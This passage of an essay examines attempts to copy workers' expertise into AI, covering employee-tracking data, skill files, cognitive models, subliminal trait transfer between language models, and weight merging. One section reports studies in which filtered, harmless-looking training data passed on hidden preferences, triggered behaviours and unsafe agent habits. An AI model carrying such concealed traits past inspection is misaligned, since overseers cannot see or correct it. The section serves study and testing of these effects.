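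Employees could not opt out at first. More than 1,800 signed a petition against the programme, according to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026). They worried about being replaced and about the software capturing passwords, immigration documents and credit card details. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. Then an engineer discovered that people across the company could see the collected data, including private conversations. Meta suspended the programme, as Washenko (2026) reported on 22 June in *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program*. As of mid-September Meta had not cancelled the programme, but said that participation would be optional if it returned. It has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

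Meta pooled everybody's behaviour. The Chinese open-source project colleague.skill copies one named colleague at a time, typically someone who is leaving. Its makers, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *COLLEAGUE.SKILL*, describe the steps:

1. A user names the colleague and supplies chat logs, emails, documents or screenshots.
2. A language model extracts two sets of material. One covers how the colleague works, including standards, procedures and rules of thumb, and the other covers how they communicate.
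3. The software writes each set to its own file and packages them as an agent skill. An agent can load both files or the work file alone.
4. Users correct the result in plain language, for instance by typing "he would not say that", and can go back to an earlier version.

For a software engineer, the work file might tell the agent to check a colleague's code for authentication problems and exposed data before minor issues. By late May 2026, the project's public gallery listed 215 skills from 165 contributors. The project also has settings for copying celebrities and people the user has a personal relationship with.

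Zhou and colleagues do not claim that a skill faithfully reproduces anyone or improves anyone's work, and they leave both questions to future studies. They also call for the explicit participation of the people copied, but the four steps do not require it, because someone else can supply the chat logs and make the corrections. At a games-media company in Shandong, staff found themselves asking questions of an AI version of a former employee, according to People's Daily's *Clones de IA generan debate sobre ética en el trabajo* (2026).

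The project set off an argument in China about what such a file contains. In *职场经验被AI“复制”，员工数字权益如何保护*, a China Youth Daily article, 刘 (2026) quotes several technology workers who were unimpressed. One called current attempts an "advanced AI search" that follows a script and imitates the surface of how someone works. Another thought that a skill file could hold only the parts of experience that can be repeated and described. The law professors in the article were more worried. Fan Wei of the Capital University of Economics and Business argued that the hunches and knacks people acquire over years of work are tacit knowledge, which in principle belongs to the worker and which companies should not take by force. Chen Bing of Nankai University would let companies make reasonable use of knowledge that workers gained mainly through their core duties, but wants consent and payment for anything more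 personal.

### Who agrees to share a skill

*When My Skill Becomes Agent Skill* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 61 professionals in human resources, management, sales or marketing each produced an agent skill and then decided whether to release it. Most writing about workers' consent relies on asking them in the abstract. Each participant spent part of an hour on a realistic task from their own field, such as handling an employee's private complaint about a manager, and explained their reasoning in writing and to two simulated coworkers. A language model turned this into a skill, which the participant could check and correct.

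The researchers had told a random half of the participants that other professionals would reuse the material, and the other half that AI systems would. In the first group, 30 of 31 people agreed (96.8 per cent), compared with 23 of 30 in the AI group (76.7 per cent). The difference is statistically significant, but there were only eight refusals in total, seven of them in the AI group, so its true size is very uncertain. Results were broadly similar when participants made a further decision about a repository they believed to be real.

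Participants in the AI group expected to lose more of the influence their expertise gave them, and more control over how others interpreted what they knew. Five of them raised the fear of being replaced, compared with one person in the human group. Participants also rated what would make them more willing, on a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much more willing. Being able to correct, restrict or withdraw the material averaged 6.03 in the AI group and 5.26 in the human group, and receiving credit averaged 6.07 and 4.97. Song and colleagues varied only who would reuse the skill, not whether people received credit or control, so the ratings are people's guesses about their own behaviour. Some participants preferred anonymity to credit, so a single rule for everyone would be hard to write.

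Three-quarters of the AI group said yes, so it would be wrong to conclude that workers mostly oppose this kind of copying. But the request covered an hour of material that they had just reviewed, and Meta's request was much larger.

### Part of a mind, or only its output?

The most ambitious behavioural model so far is Centaur, which Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) call a "foundation model of human cognition" in a paper published in *Nature* in 2025. They fine-tuned a language model on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. It then predicted the choices of people left out of the training data, usually better than the specialised models psychologists had built by hand. Centaur doesn't copy any particular person, but the argument about it also applies to copies of individuals.

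Centaur's critics accept that it predicts well but deny that this makes it a model of thinking. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls it a step towards a model of behaviour without cognition, since it proposes no mechanism by which people choose. The same training would probably work on any data with statistical regularities, whether or not a mind produced them. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that researchers who compare only outputs will rate a system that thinks and one that doesn't as equals. It says Centaur's makers assume functionalism, roughly the view that a thing has a mental ability if it performs that ability's function, and need to justify this assumption. It argues that the resemblance between artificial neural networks and brains is not enough, because the two differ in fundamental ways.

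The student without a boss illustrates the critics' point. The student knows from experience that they have no boss, while the model infers it from a fact about students. The model can therefore give the same answer as the student without containing anything from the student's mind.

The opposing view is stronger for skills than for memories. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle distinguished knowing that something is so from knowing how to do something, and people can often do a job without being able to state everything it involves. If a skill is simply the ability to respond well to new cases, then a system that responds to them as the expert would has acquired the skill, however it works inside. Zhou and colleagues take a middle position, that parts of a person's knowledge and judgement can go into a file without the file being a copy of the person.

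I find the functionalist view reasonable for skills, but it implies a demanding test that no study described here has passed. The copy would have to match the expert on unfamiliar cases as well as familiar ones, and change its answer whenever a changed detail would have changed the expert's. Passing would show that the copy had reproduced the ability, but the critics could still be right about the mechanism. That distinction matters much more for any claim that the copy has experiences of its own than for the expert's livelihood, since an employer can replace someone with a system that merely imitates their output.

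### The physicians' records

The laboratory in the invented case could use all three methods. It could put a physician's old cases into the model's context, or ask the 200 physicians to explain their reasoning and write the answers up as a skill file. The skill file would be the easiest to inspect, but it can contain only what the physicians can put into words, and the laboratory's premise is that they notice things they never write down. The economic games are another reason to prefer records of what people did over their accounts of it.

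That leaves fine-tuning on the ten years of records. Each training example would pair what the physician knew at some point with what they did next, such as ordering a test or making a referral. The engineers must cut the record off at that point, because later notes often reveal the diagnosis. Test orders are especially useful because a physician who orders an unusual blood test reveals a suspicion, even if the notes never mention it.

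But the records may not contain whatever prompted the suspicion. If the physician ordered the test because of the way a patient walked, and nobody wrote that down, the record contains an ordinary case followed by an unusual test. A model trained on many such examples might learn to order the test more often without learning when it is appropriate. It may also pick up unwanted habits.

Normalised accuracy would be badly misleading here. Suppose that a physician works through 100 old cases and reaches the same diagnosis as ordinary colleagues in 90 of them. In the other ten, she identifies illnesses that they miss. When she repeats the exercise some months later, she reaches the same diagnosis as before in 92 cases. A model of an ordinary doctor would match her in the 90 easy cases, for a normalised accuracy of 90 ÷ 92, or 98 per cent, but it would reproduce none of the judgement that the laboratory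 is paying for. The laboratory should report accuracy on the difficult cases separately, and it will need many more than ten of them to measure this reliably.

The final test should be whether the component helps the medical AI make correct diagnoses, not whether it agrees with the physicians, who also make mistakes. The records show which diagnoses later proved right, so the laboratory can compare the AI's accuracy with and without the component on cases from after the training period. It should also train a second version on the same quantity of records from ordinary physicians. If that version improves accuracy just as much, the gain came from having more medical records, and the laboratory has no grounds to advertise the component as capturing the judgement of 200 exceptional doctors.

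## Separating a useful part from the rest of a mind

Even if the component trained on the physicians' records passes its test, and the medical AI catches more of the illnesses that other doctors miss, the laboratory would not know what else the component contains. Its engineers wanted only the physicians' judgement, and whether they can isolate it depends on how far a mind consists of separate parts. Evidence on this comes from brain injuries, animal experiments and, since 2025, AI models trained on each other's output.

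### Abilities that come apart

Brain injuries sometimes take away one ability and spare others. In 1953 a surgeon operated on Henry Molaison, an American with severe epilepsy, and removed much of the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, from both sides. Molaison could no longer form lasting memories of events. But over several days he got better at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, even though he didn't remember practising. Remembering events and learning hand skills must therefore depend, at least partly, on different tissue. Some losses are even narrower. Sotala and Valpola point out that an adult can lose colour vision through damage to a single area of the visual cortex.

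The philosopher Jerry Fodor argued in *The Modularity of Mind* (1983) that vision and parts of language are modules, fast specialised systems that cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows. That is why two lines in an optical illusion still look unequal after you have measured them. Fodor thought general reasoning was different, because anything a person knows might bear on what they ought to conclude. Diagnosis looks like general reasoning, since a physician may connect a rash to a holiday that the patient mentioned in passing. On Fodor's view, then, the laboratory has chosen one of the abilities least likely to be separable from the rest of the mind.

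Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines a market in mental modules. Once human minds run as software, researchers learn to isolate single modules and connect them to modules from other people's minds. Modules that follow a common standard can work with more partners, so standards spread, and some modules only translate between standards. People start by renting modules for arithmetic, then for language, and finally hire "executive-modules" to run their lives. Those who still do their own thinking, as some people knit their own cardigans, are gradually outcompeted.

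Bostrom considers the objection that a mathematics module might have to fit a particular language module, and both a particular executive module, in which case the most efficient bundle would be roughly a human mind. He sees no compelling reason to be confident of this, since human-type minds may be the best design only under the limits of human neurology. This leaves open the possibility that a different bundle would be more efficient, but it is no evidence that human minds contain detachable modules, as the scenario assumes.

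Bostrom's main worry is that trading modules could produce a rich and inventive society in which no one is conscious. We don't usually think that a company feels anything beyond what its staff feel, or that a surgeon who removes an epileptic brain region harms the region itself. A society of traded modules could consist entirely of such things. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, he called such a society "a Disneyland without children". He uses the scenario to challenge the assumption that evolution will continue to lead to good outcomes, not as a prediction. But it poses a problem for a regulator who approves components one at a time, because individually harmless sales could add up to a disaster, as with the purchases in Moravec's computer network.

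### Abilities that don't

If injury to a brain region removes an ability, the region is necessary for that ability but may not contain all of it. A car needs its battery to start, but it also needs many other parts to drive.

In the first half of the twentieth century, the psychologist Karl Lashley trained rats to run mazes, then removed pieces of cortex to find where the memory was stored. The amount he removed affected their memory more than the location did. Molaison's case shows that location can matter too, but isolating a memory is still difficult. A memory draws on cells in several regions, and a single connection between two cells can take part in many memories, so changing connections to remove one memory may alter others. Sotala and Valpola note that long-term memories form first in the hippocampus and gradually consolidate in the cortex, so what a physician learned from one patient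 ten years ago may no longer be stored where it first formed.

Sotala and Valpola also argue more broadly that all areas of the cortex run variations of one basic algorithm, and differ mainly because each has specialised in a different kind of information. Their best evidence comes from experiments in which surgeons rerouted signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets (the paper says kittens) to the area that normally handles sound, which then developed visual representations. People can likewise learn to see, to a limited extent, through a device that presses patterns onto the tongue, and mice born with an extra gene for a light-sensitive pigment developed primate-like colour vision.

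Other findings fit the claim less well. The rerouted ferret cortex formed a less orderly map of visual angles than normal visual cortex does. In 2018, researchers at the Allen Institute compared gene activity in two distant areas of the mouse cortex. Most types of inhibitory neuron, which restrain other neurons, appeared in both areas, but most types of excitatory neuron, which drive them, appeared in only one. The claim also leaves out most of the human brain's neurons, because about 69 billion of the 86 billion are in the cerebellum, which has a very different layout. None of this refutes Sotala and Valpola, partly because they give no rule for when a "variation" becomes a different algorithm. Cortical areas have a lot in common, but nobody has shown that they all compute the same thing.

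Even if every area follows the same procedure, that helps much more with joining minds than with separating their parts. What distinguishes a physician's judgement from her colleagues' must then lie in learned connections, which also hold her memories, habits and preferences.

### Knowledge and preferences

The neurologist Antonio Damasio described a patient he called Elliot, who had frontal lobe damage from a tumour and the operation to remove it. Elliot still did well on intelligence tests, but his emotions had gone flat, he made ruinous decisions about money and work, and he could spend an afternoon deciding how to sort his papers. His case suggests that knowledge can survive without the feelings that used to guide it, but that a skill such as making decisions may need both.

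Medical testing shows the problem in numbers. Suppose that *p* is the chance that a patient has an illness, *B* is the benefit of testing someone who has it, and *C* is the cost of testing someone who doesn't. A test is worth ordering when *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *C* ÷ (*B* + *C*)

The left side is medical knowledge, and the right side is a preference about how much worse it is to miss an illness than to run a needless test. Suppose one physician puts a patient's risk at 2 per cent and considers a miss 99 times as bad as a needless test, so her threshold for testing is 1 per cent. A colleague puts the same patient's risk at 6 per cent and considers a miss 19 times as bad, so the colleague's threshold is 5 per cent. Both order the test, and the records look identical. More records would show which symptoms raise each physician's suspicion, but they could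 not distinguish someone who overestimates every risk from someone who is more afraid of missing things. Asking the physicians for their estimates would help, if they act on the estimates they report.

To test whether knowledge and skill can transfer without preferences, the question that Sotala and Valpola left open, a developer has to name a skill and a list of preferences. Separation succeeds if the host system with the component performs the skill about as well as the source person, and on every listed preference behaves as it would have without the component. Put this way, the question probably has no single answer. A physician's threshold for testing is part of how she diagnoses, so the host needs some threshold, hers or another. Her loyalty to a particular hospital has no such role. (Some people would want certain human motives to come across, for safety's sake.)

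### What AI models pick up from each other

Nobody has tried the experiment on a person. The nearest evidence is an effect in language models called subliminal learning, which Cloud, Le and colleagues reported in 2025. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Researchers instruct a model, the "teacher", to love owls.
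2. They ask it to continue lists of random-looking numbers, and throw away any answer that contains anything else.
3. They train a fresh copy of the original model, the "student", on those numbers, without the instruction.
4. They ask the student to name its favourite animal.

The student often names the owl, though it has seen only numbers. The effect depends heavily on the training method. Feng and colleagues used 25,800 number lists from a cat-loving teacher, and the student named the cat 3 per cent of the time when training could adjust all its weights, but 87 per cent of the time when training adjusted only a very small set of added weights.

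Cloud and colleagues found that the preference passed between models built from the same base model, but not from one of OpenAI's models to one of Alibaba's. Hatami, Aalishah and Monosov (2026), in *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models*, explain why a shared start could matter. Treat a model's weights as a point in space. The teacher lies a short distance *ε* from the starting point, in direction *d*, and a training step moves the student from that same starting point by *δ*. The student's squared distance from the teacher then changes by:

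|*δ*|² − 2*ε*(*δ* · *d*)

The last term measures how far the step moves the student in the teacher's direction. If it moves the student that way at all, a small enough step brings the student closer to the teacher. The teacher's preference for owls is part of what separates it from the starting point, so the step can move the student towards that preference too. A model with a different starting point need not move towards it.

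In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) trace subliminal learning to one fixed shift in the model's internal activity. The teacher's instruction causes this shift, and the student learns to imitate it. When they undid the shift in the student, more than half of the acquired preference disappeared. Different models represent the same concept with different shifts, which would explain why the effect rarely transfers from one model to another.

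Skills can pass this way too, and a single shift can't fully explain how. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher model to count letters in a string of words. The original model was right 27.3 per cent of the time, and the teacher 95.2 per cent. They then trained a student on the teacher's answers to 11,000 unrelated requests, after removing anything about letters or spelling. The student scored 59.8 per cent, while the best single shift they could construct scored 48.8. A student built on a different base model scored only 9.5 per cent, against 9.3 for a control. This is the laboratory's worry in reverse, because a skill nobody asked for can be copied along with ordinary text.

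Subliminal learning can transfer a preference whether training changes all of a model's weights or only a small added set. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that the effect peaked at a medium number of added weights and vanished when all the weights could change, which suggested it might be a quirk of the training method. Feng and colleagues showed that the peak came from using one learning rate for every size. When they tuned the rate for each size, the smallest sets of added weights transferred the preference best, and with 500,000 examples even full training transferred it strongly.

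Two other experiments resemble the physicians' case more closely, because the student trains on a teacher's answers to ordinary test questions. In *Imprinting*, Tang and Yen (2026) used 22 short scenarios to make two teachers from one model. One teacher was more willing to risk harm to people to meet its objective, and the other was more inclined to avoid it. Both answered the same science and reasoning questions, and Tang and Yen kept only correct answers, none of which concerned safety. Students built on other base models then trained on one teacher's answers or the other's, and generally got better at the questions. On a separate test, which pits a business goal against a stated risk to people, one student avoided the harm 58.7 per cent of the time after learning from the cautious teacher and 31.0 per cent after learning from the other. A student built on an IBM model showed a gap of 23.5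 percentage points. The effect was weaker with teachers from a second model family, and for one student it almost disappeared.

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did something similar with opinions. They trained each teacher model to answer survey questions like one of two groups that differed in politics, education or religion. The teachers then labelled 5,000 questions from each of three ordinary task sets, including school mathematics. In every combination they tested, student models trained on those labels leaned towards the opinions of their own teacher's group.

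### Why brains may differ

These results don't measure what happens when an AI learns from a person. The strict form of subliminal learning needs a teacher and student that start from the same model, or nearly the same one, and a physician's brain shares no weights with the host system. Tang and Yen's result doesn't need a shared starting model, but their teachers and students were still all language models, which produce text in much the same way.

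The traits were also artificial. Researchers added them last, with a one-sentence instruction or a short round of training. A preference that developed alongside a skill over thirty years of practice might be much harder to separate from it. Or it might be easier, since injuries show that some functions are separate in the brain, and nobody designed the models to have that separation.

All of these students copied a teacher's output, so the experiments are relevant to behavioural copies, such as a component trained on work records, but hardly at all to extracting part of a brain emulation. They do show that correct, harmless-looking training material can carry a trait that nobody can see in it. A developer who claims to have copied only the skill should have to demonstrate that.

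### Checking for unwanted carry-over

The basic check is a subtraction. Hatami and colleagues trained two students on identical images of coloured shapes, with number labels from a biased teacher in one case and a neutral teacher in the other:

carry-over = rate of the trait in the student − rate of the trait in the control

The difference reached about 10 percentage points for favourite animals. Without the control, it would have been impossible to tell a transferred preference from a side effect of training on shapes and numbers.

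The test has to use the full amount of data. Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*, gave teachers 16 different favourite animals. The teacher's favourite was the student's strongest preference for only two of the 16 animals with 1,000 examples, but for 14 with 40,000. With the smaller set, a tiger-loving teacher might produce a student that favoured lions. A small pilot could therefore miss a trait or point to the wrong one.

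Testing also has to use the instructions and settings that customers will use. Nief and colleagues trained a student that mentioned wolves in 50.4 per cent of its answers with the standard opening instruction and 12.9 per cent without it. Some traits appear only in response to a trigger. Dubiński and colleagues had one teacher that answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. Its students, which had trained only on numbers, answered in French on 23.5 per cent of such prompts and never for men's names. Testing also needs more than direct questions. Feng and colleagues found students that gave a harmless answer when asked about their favourite animal but mentioned the teacher's in everyday replies.

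Inspecting the training data is a poor substitute for testing the trained model. Dang, Xie and Younis (*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, 2026) filtered the records of AI agents with unsafe habits until the remaining actions were, if anything, more cautious than a normal agent's, but the habits still transferred. Tang and Yen had other models reword every answer, which sometimes narrowed and sometimes widened the gap between their student models but never eliminated it.

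Repairs after training are unreliable too, and one that works for one trait may not work for another. Tang and Yen tried preference training, which shows a model a better and a worse answer to the same request. It made both students more careful, but the gap between the student with the harm-accepting teacher and the one with an ordinary teacher only shrank from about 15 points to about 13. Training directly on examples of safe answers cut harm avoidance to around 3 per cent in both. Liu and colleagues found the opposite pattern for political opinions. Training on a balanced set of example answers removed the leaning, while preference training on a balanced set barely changed it.

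Engineers can also succeed in removing an unwanted habit but lose most of the useful skill with it. Suppose the component helps the medical AI catch 70 in 100 rare illnesses instead of 60, but also makes it refer far more patients to specialists. The engineers train the referral habit away, and the AI then catches only 61. Either the habit produced most of the improvement, or their method cannot remove the habit without removing the skill. In both cases, the laboratory has no separate "diagnostic judgement" component to sell.

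### What might come with the physicians' judgement

Much of the carry-over in the invented case would come directly from the records, without any hidden channel. The engineers plan to train on a physician's referrals, and those referrals reflect which specialists she trusts and which hospital employs her. A model that learns to predict them will learn to send patients to the same places, unless the engineers remove the names and anything else that reveals the destination.

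The choice of physicians also introduces a bias. Colleagues admire these 200 for catching what others miss, but a physician can do that by testing almost everybody. If that is how these physicians do it, the component would consist largely of a low threshold for testing, which the laboratory could have achieved simply by telling its AI to order more tests.

Other biases are harder to see because they distort the records themselves. If the physicians tended to take chest pain less seriously in women, they would have tested fewer women and found fewer of their heart problems. The records would then seem to confirm that women with chest pain are usually fine. A component trained on those records could repeat the mistake and still score well against the recorded diagnoses, so the laboratory needs results from some patients who were tested whether or not a physician suspected a heart problem.

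The laboratory can test for the rest of the list by editing cases. Engineers would change the patient's sex, insurer or hospital, keep every symptom the same, and see whether the recommendation changes. Some changes in the recommendation will be right, since sex alters the odds of many illnesses, and independent specialists would have to judge which. The laboratory can reuse its comparison with ordinary physicians as a control. This would work best if both groups answered the same old cases, because the two components would then differ only in whose answers they learned from. Engineers could then look for differences in caution or referrals as well as in skill. The comparison would miss any bias that both groups share, and no test of this kind will find a loyalty that nobody listed.

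## Joining the copied part to the AI

A component that passes these tests can't help patients until the laboratory joins it to the medical AI. Writers on mind copying have mostly imagined joining brains, either to each other or to a machine that behaves like one. Engineers routinely merge trained neural networks by doing arithmetic on their weights. Their methods are far more practical, but they depend on features of artificial networks that brains don't have.

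### Three routes for joining minds

Sotala and Valpola start with a direct link between two brains, modelled on the corpus callosum, a bundle of 200 to 250 million fibres that connects the brain's left and right halves. Surgeons sometimes cut it to control severe epilepsy. Afterwards, each half has its own knowledge, preferences and attention, which Sotala and Valpola take to mean that the patient now has two conscious minds. Linking two brains should therefore produce one mind with a single focus of attention and access to everything both brains know. Cutting the link would bring back two minds, neither of which could consult the other's knowledge. They think such a link could work in principle but don't recommend it, partly because the joined pair could attend to only one thing at a time.

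They prefer an "exocortex", an artificial extension of the cortex that a person wears and gradually learns to think with. People could then connect their exocortices to each other. The argument that a brain would accept such a device rests on a theory of attention called biased competition. Each area of the cortex responds mostly to its own main input, but that input often fits several interpretations, and signals from other areas help decide between them. For example, someone who half-hears a word that could be "bear" or "pear" is more likely to hear "pear" while looking at a fruit bowl. Because the areas all influence each other this way, they tend to settle on the same object at the same time. An exocortex could take part in this process if it followed the same rules and had enough connections to the brain for each to influence which interpretation the other settles on.

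The signals would mean nothing at first. Each area would have to learn from experience what activity on the other side predicts, as it does with its natural neighbours. Sotala and Valpola compare this to learning a new skill or recovering from a brain injury, and expect it to take "at least days but more likely months or even years". They cite an experiment in which rats learned to adjust the output of their motor cortex using feedback that electrodes delivered to their visual cortex. After this learning, a standard interface might let people connect immediately, even with those they had never connected with before.

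The remaining route is to emulate both brains first. If Albert's and Bob's brains ran on one computer, connecting a neuron of Albert's to a neuron of Bob's would be no harder than connecting two of Albert's. Developers could also try many patterns of connection on copies and delete the copies in which they failed, provided the copies agreed. Developers could add a million connections in an instant, but they would still have to find out which neurons to connect or wait for the emulations to learn to use the connections.

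Of the three, the exocortex is closest to a host system that takes in part of a person. But Sotala and Valpola designed it to behave like cortex, which today's language models are not designed to do.

### How many connections a link needs

Sotala and Valpola guess that a link between minds would need about as many connections as the corpus callosum has, "probably at least millions". Some recent evidence suggests that a fraction of that number is enough. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) tested four people who had undergone the epilepsy operation, three of whom had had the whole bundle cut. When someone touched one of these three patients' fingers, the patient could find the spot with the same hand but not the matching spot on the other hand. One woman was right in 26 of 26 trials within a hand and 4 of 30 across hands.

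The fourth patient still had about a centimetre of the bundle, at the back. The corpus callosum is roughly ten centimetres long, so he would have had 20 to 25 million fibres left if they were evenly spread. The researchers expected the two halves of his brain to share only visual information, but he scored 10 out of 10 within and across hands and showed no disconnection in any other test. *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, a study based on scans of patients after this operation, reports that a small remnant can keep the two halves fully integrated.

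He is only one patient, and unlike the brains of two strangers, the halves of his brain had worked together for 22 years before the operation. He also took the tests about six years after it, whereas some similar patients who took them within months did show partial disconnection. Bekir and colleagues think his brain may have reorganised itself around the surviving fibres, which would fit the slow learning that Sotala and Valpola predict. The tests measure whether information crosses between the halves, not whether there is one consciousness. Other researchers have reported that patients with a complete cut can respond with either hand to things on either side. Bekir and colleagues suspect that in those patients one half of the brain was picking up clues from what the body did.

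Current implants fall far short of even the smaller number. Neuralink's N1 has more than 1,000 electrodes, according to Medical Design & Development's *Musk Says Neuralink Will Begin ‘High-Volume’ Production of Brain Implants*. IBTimes UK's *Musk Announces Neuralink With 3X Capability* reports that in January 2026 the company's owner, Elon Musk, promised a version with "3X capability" later in the year, but tripling the electrodes would give only about 3,000. Fierce Biotech's *Precision Neuroscience study explores 1st human recipients* describes a thin film of 1,024 electrodes, made by Precision Neuroscience, that surgeons slide onto the surface of the brain through a slit in the skull. Surgeons placed four of these films in one patient in 2024, according to Nexithon Technologies' *Precision's Brain Atlas* (2026), though US regulators have cleared them only for stays of less than 30 days.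 Columbia Engineering describes a chip with 65,536 electrodes that can record through 1,024 channels at once and stimulate the brain through 16,384.

| Link | Channels | Natural fibres for each channel |
|---|---|---|
| Neuralink N1 | just over 1,000 | 200,000 to 250,000 |
| Four Precision films | 4,096 | 49,000 to 61,000 |
| Columbia chip, recording | 1,024 | 195,000 to 244,000 |
| Columbia chip, stimulating | 16,384 | 12,000 to 15,000 |

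The comparison makes the implants look better than they are, because a natural fibre carries the pulses of one neuron to particular targets, while an electrode on the surface picks up or disturbs many neurons at once. Sotala and Valpola called the problem "merely one of scaling up" and pointed to a 96-electrode array from 2006. Precision's four films have about 43 times as many electrodes, a doubling about every three years. At that rate, a patient could have a million electrodes around 2050 and 200 million in the 2070s. This projection is based on only two, very different devices, so it shows little more than that the wait would be long.

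### Adding trained networks together

Engineers can join artificial networks without any link, by combining their weights into one new network. Suppose several developers each take the same base model, with weights *w*₀, and train their copy for a different task. Copy *i* ends up with weights *w*ᵢ. Its task vector is the change that training made:

*t*ᵢ = *w*ᵢ − *w*₀

To merge the copies, an engineer multiplies each task vector by a chosen strength *k*ᵢ and adds them all to the base:

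*w* = *w*₀ + Σ *k*ᵢ*t*ᵢ

The merged model is the same size as the base and needs no further training. Merging works best when the changes are small and don't conflict. A small change to the weights alters a model's output by roughly the same amount whether or not another small change accompanies it, so the effects add up. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, shows that under standard assumptions a task vector approximates a gradient step, which is a step in the direction that improves task performance fastest. The copies also need the same architecture. The method in *Separating Common and Unique Directions for Model Merging* (2026), for example, doesn't cover merging across different architectures.

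When the changes do conflict, engineers call the result interference. *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models* (Lee, Eo and colleagues, 2026) measures it at each weight as the average of the squared changes minus the square of the average change. If training in mathematics raises a weight by 0.4 and training in coding lowers it by 0.4, the average change is 0, the interference is 0.16, and the merged model keeps neither change. If only the mathematics training moves the weight, the average change is 0.2, the interference is 0.04, and the merged model keeps half of the change.

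Lee and colleagues tried 22 merges of up to eight specialist models, and seven came out much worse than the base model. In one of these, the specialists in mathematics and coding scored 84.4 and 81.8 per cent on a test of school mathematics, but the merged model scored 22.0. On a coding test it scored 13.4 per cent, below even the mathematics specialist's 34.1.

Adding more models makes the problem harder. Lee and colleagues assume that each task vector contains a useful part, common to all the specialists, and an independent random disturbance with variance *v*. If an engineer adds *n* of them at the same strength *k*, their formula gives the total disturbance a standard deviation of:

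*k*√(*nv*)

Merging four times as many models therefore doubles the disturbance. The engineer can reduce *k* to compensate, but this also weakens anything that only one specialist has learned. If the laboratory built a separate model of each of its 200 physicians and averaged them, a habit of attention unique to one physician would enter the merged model at half a per cent of its strength. Averaging would preserve what the physicians have in common, which is also what they are most likely to share with ordinary doctors.

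It is unclear whether similar task vectors merge better than unrelated ones. By Lee and colleagues' measure, identical task vectors cause no interference. But *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment in which making task vectors more alike ruined the merged model, even though each separate model stayed equally good at its own task. The findings may be compatible, because averaging ten similar changes leaves a weight about where each model's training put it, while adding them at full strength moves it about ten times as far.

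Improving specialist models can also make them merge less well. Lee and colleagues trained one model on Japanese web pages and another on biomedical abstracts. Further training at a higher learning rate improved each model in its own field, but merging them then damaged performance.

Engineers would like to predict bad merges before building the merged model. Lee and colleagues compute a warning score from the weights alone, in minutes. It flagged 5 of the 7 bad merges and none of the 15 harmless ones, then correctly predicted 12 of 14 new cases. *Watch Where You Linearize* (2026) instead estimates how one task's vector would change another model's answers to a few sample inputs. Its forecasts are accurate for nearby merges if the calculation starts from the model receiving the change.

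Lee and colleagues also propose a repair that averages the changes, then shrinks them and deletes the small ones, using a higher cut-off where there is more interference. This raised the failed merger's score on school mathematics from 22.0 to 81.4. On harder problems, the repaired merger scored only 30.2, compared with 53.6 for the mathematics specialist. The repair mostly keeps the result close to the base model, which prevents damage but can also discard much of what the merger was meant to add.

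### Two networks that average to nothing

Copies of one base model start from the same weights, so a unit in one copy usually does much the same job as the unit in the same place in another. This makes the copies easier to average. Units in networks trained from different random starts don't match up this way, and averaging two such networks can fail completely even when each performs perfectly on its own.

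The function relu(*x*) returns *x* if *x* is positive and 0 otherwise. Network A has two hidden units, which compute relu(*x*) and relu(−*x*), and it subtracts the second from the first. The result equals *x* for any number *x*, so A returns its input. Network B is the same network with its hidden units swapped, so it also returns *x*. The third row of this table shows the network made by averaging their weights.

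| Network | Weight into unit 1 | Weight into unit 2 | Weight out of unit 1 | Weight out of unit 2 | Output when *x* = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| B | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | 3 |
| Average of A and B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B with its units reordered | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| Average after reordering | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 | 3 |

Every weight in the plain average is zero, so the network returns 0 for every input. To fix this, an engineer gives both networks the same inputs and checks which units respond to the same ones. A's unit 1 and B's unit 2 both respond to positive numbers, so they match. The engineer reorders B's units along with their weights, which doesn't change B's output. Averaging the two networks then gives one that returns *x*.

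Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, do this for real networks, matching units by either their responses or their weights. Trying every order is impossible, because even a small network with three layers of 512 units has about 10^3498 of them. Their fastest method finds a good match in seconds to minutes. With it, they merged two image-recognition networks, trained separately from different random starts, with no loss of performance anywhere along the line between them. Networks trained on a much larger set of images still lost some performance when merged. According to *Mode Combinability* (2023), the method also at first required networks 16 or 32 times wider than usual. Ainsworth and colleagues also constructed a pair of networks that cannot be merged without loss under any reordering.

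### Why brains don't match

The repair worked because A and B had the same number of units, any unit could take any other's place, and the engineer could see every weight. None of this is true of two people, whose brains have different numbers of neurons, connected in different ways. A neuron also has a type, a chemistry and a position, so nobody can renumber it and move its thousands of connections to match. No instrument can record how every neuron in both brains responds to the same scene. A neuron that helps a cardiologist recognise an abnormal heartbeat may have no counterpart in the brain of someone who never learned to read a heart trace.

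Brains do match on a coarser scale. Nexithon Technologies reports that Precision combined recordings from 70 patients into one map. The areas for individual fingers appeared in the same order from patient to patient, with neighbouring areas 0.8 to 2 millimetres apart. A surgeon could use such a map to decide roughly where to put an implant, but it is too coarse to show individual neurons, since a cubic millimetre of cortex contains thousands of them. Developers have usually had to retrain the software that interprets brain signals for every new patient, and Precision hopes that pooled data will change this.

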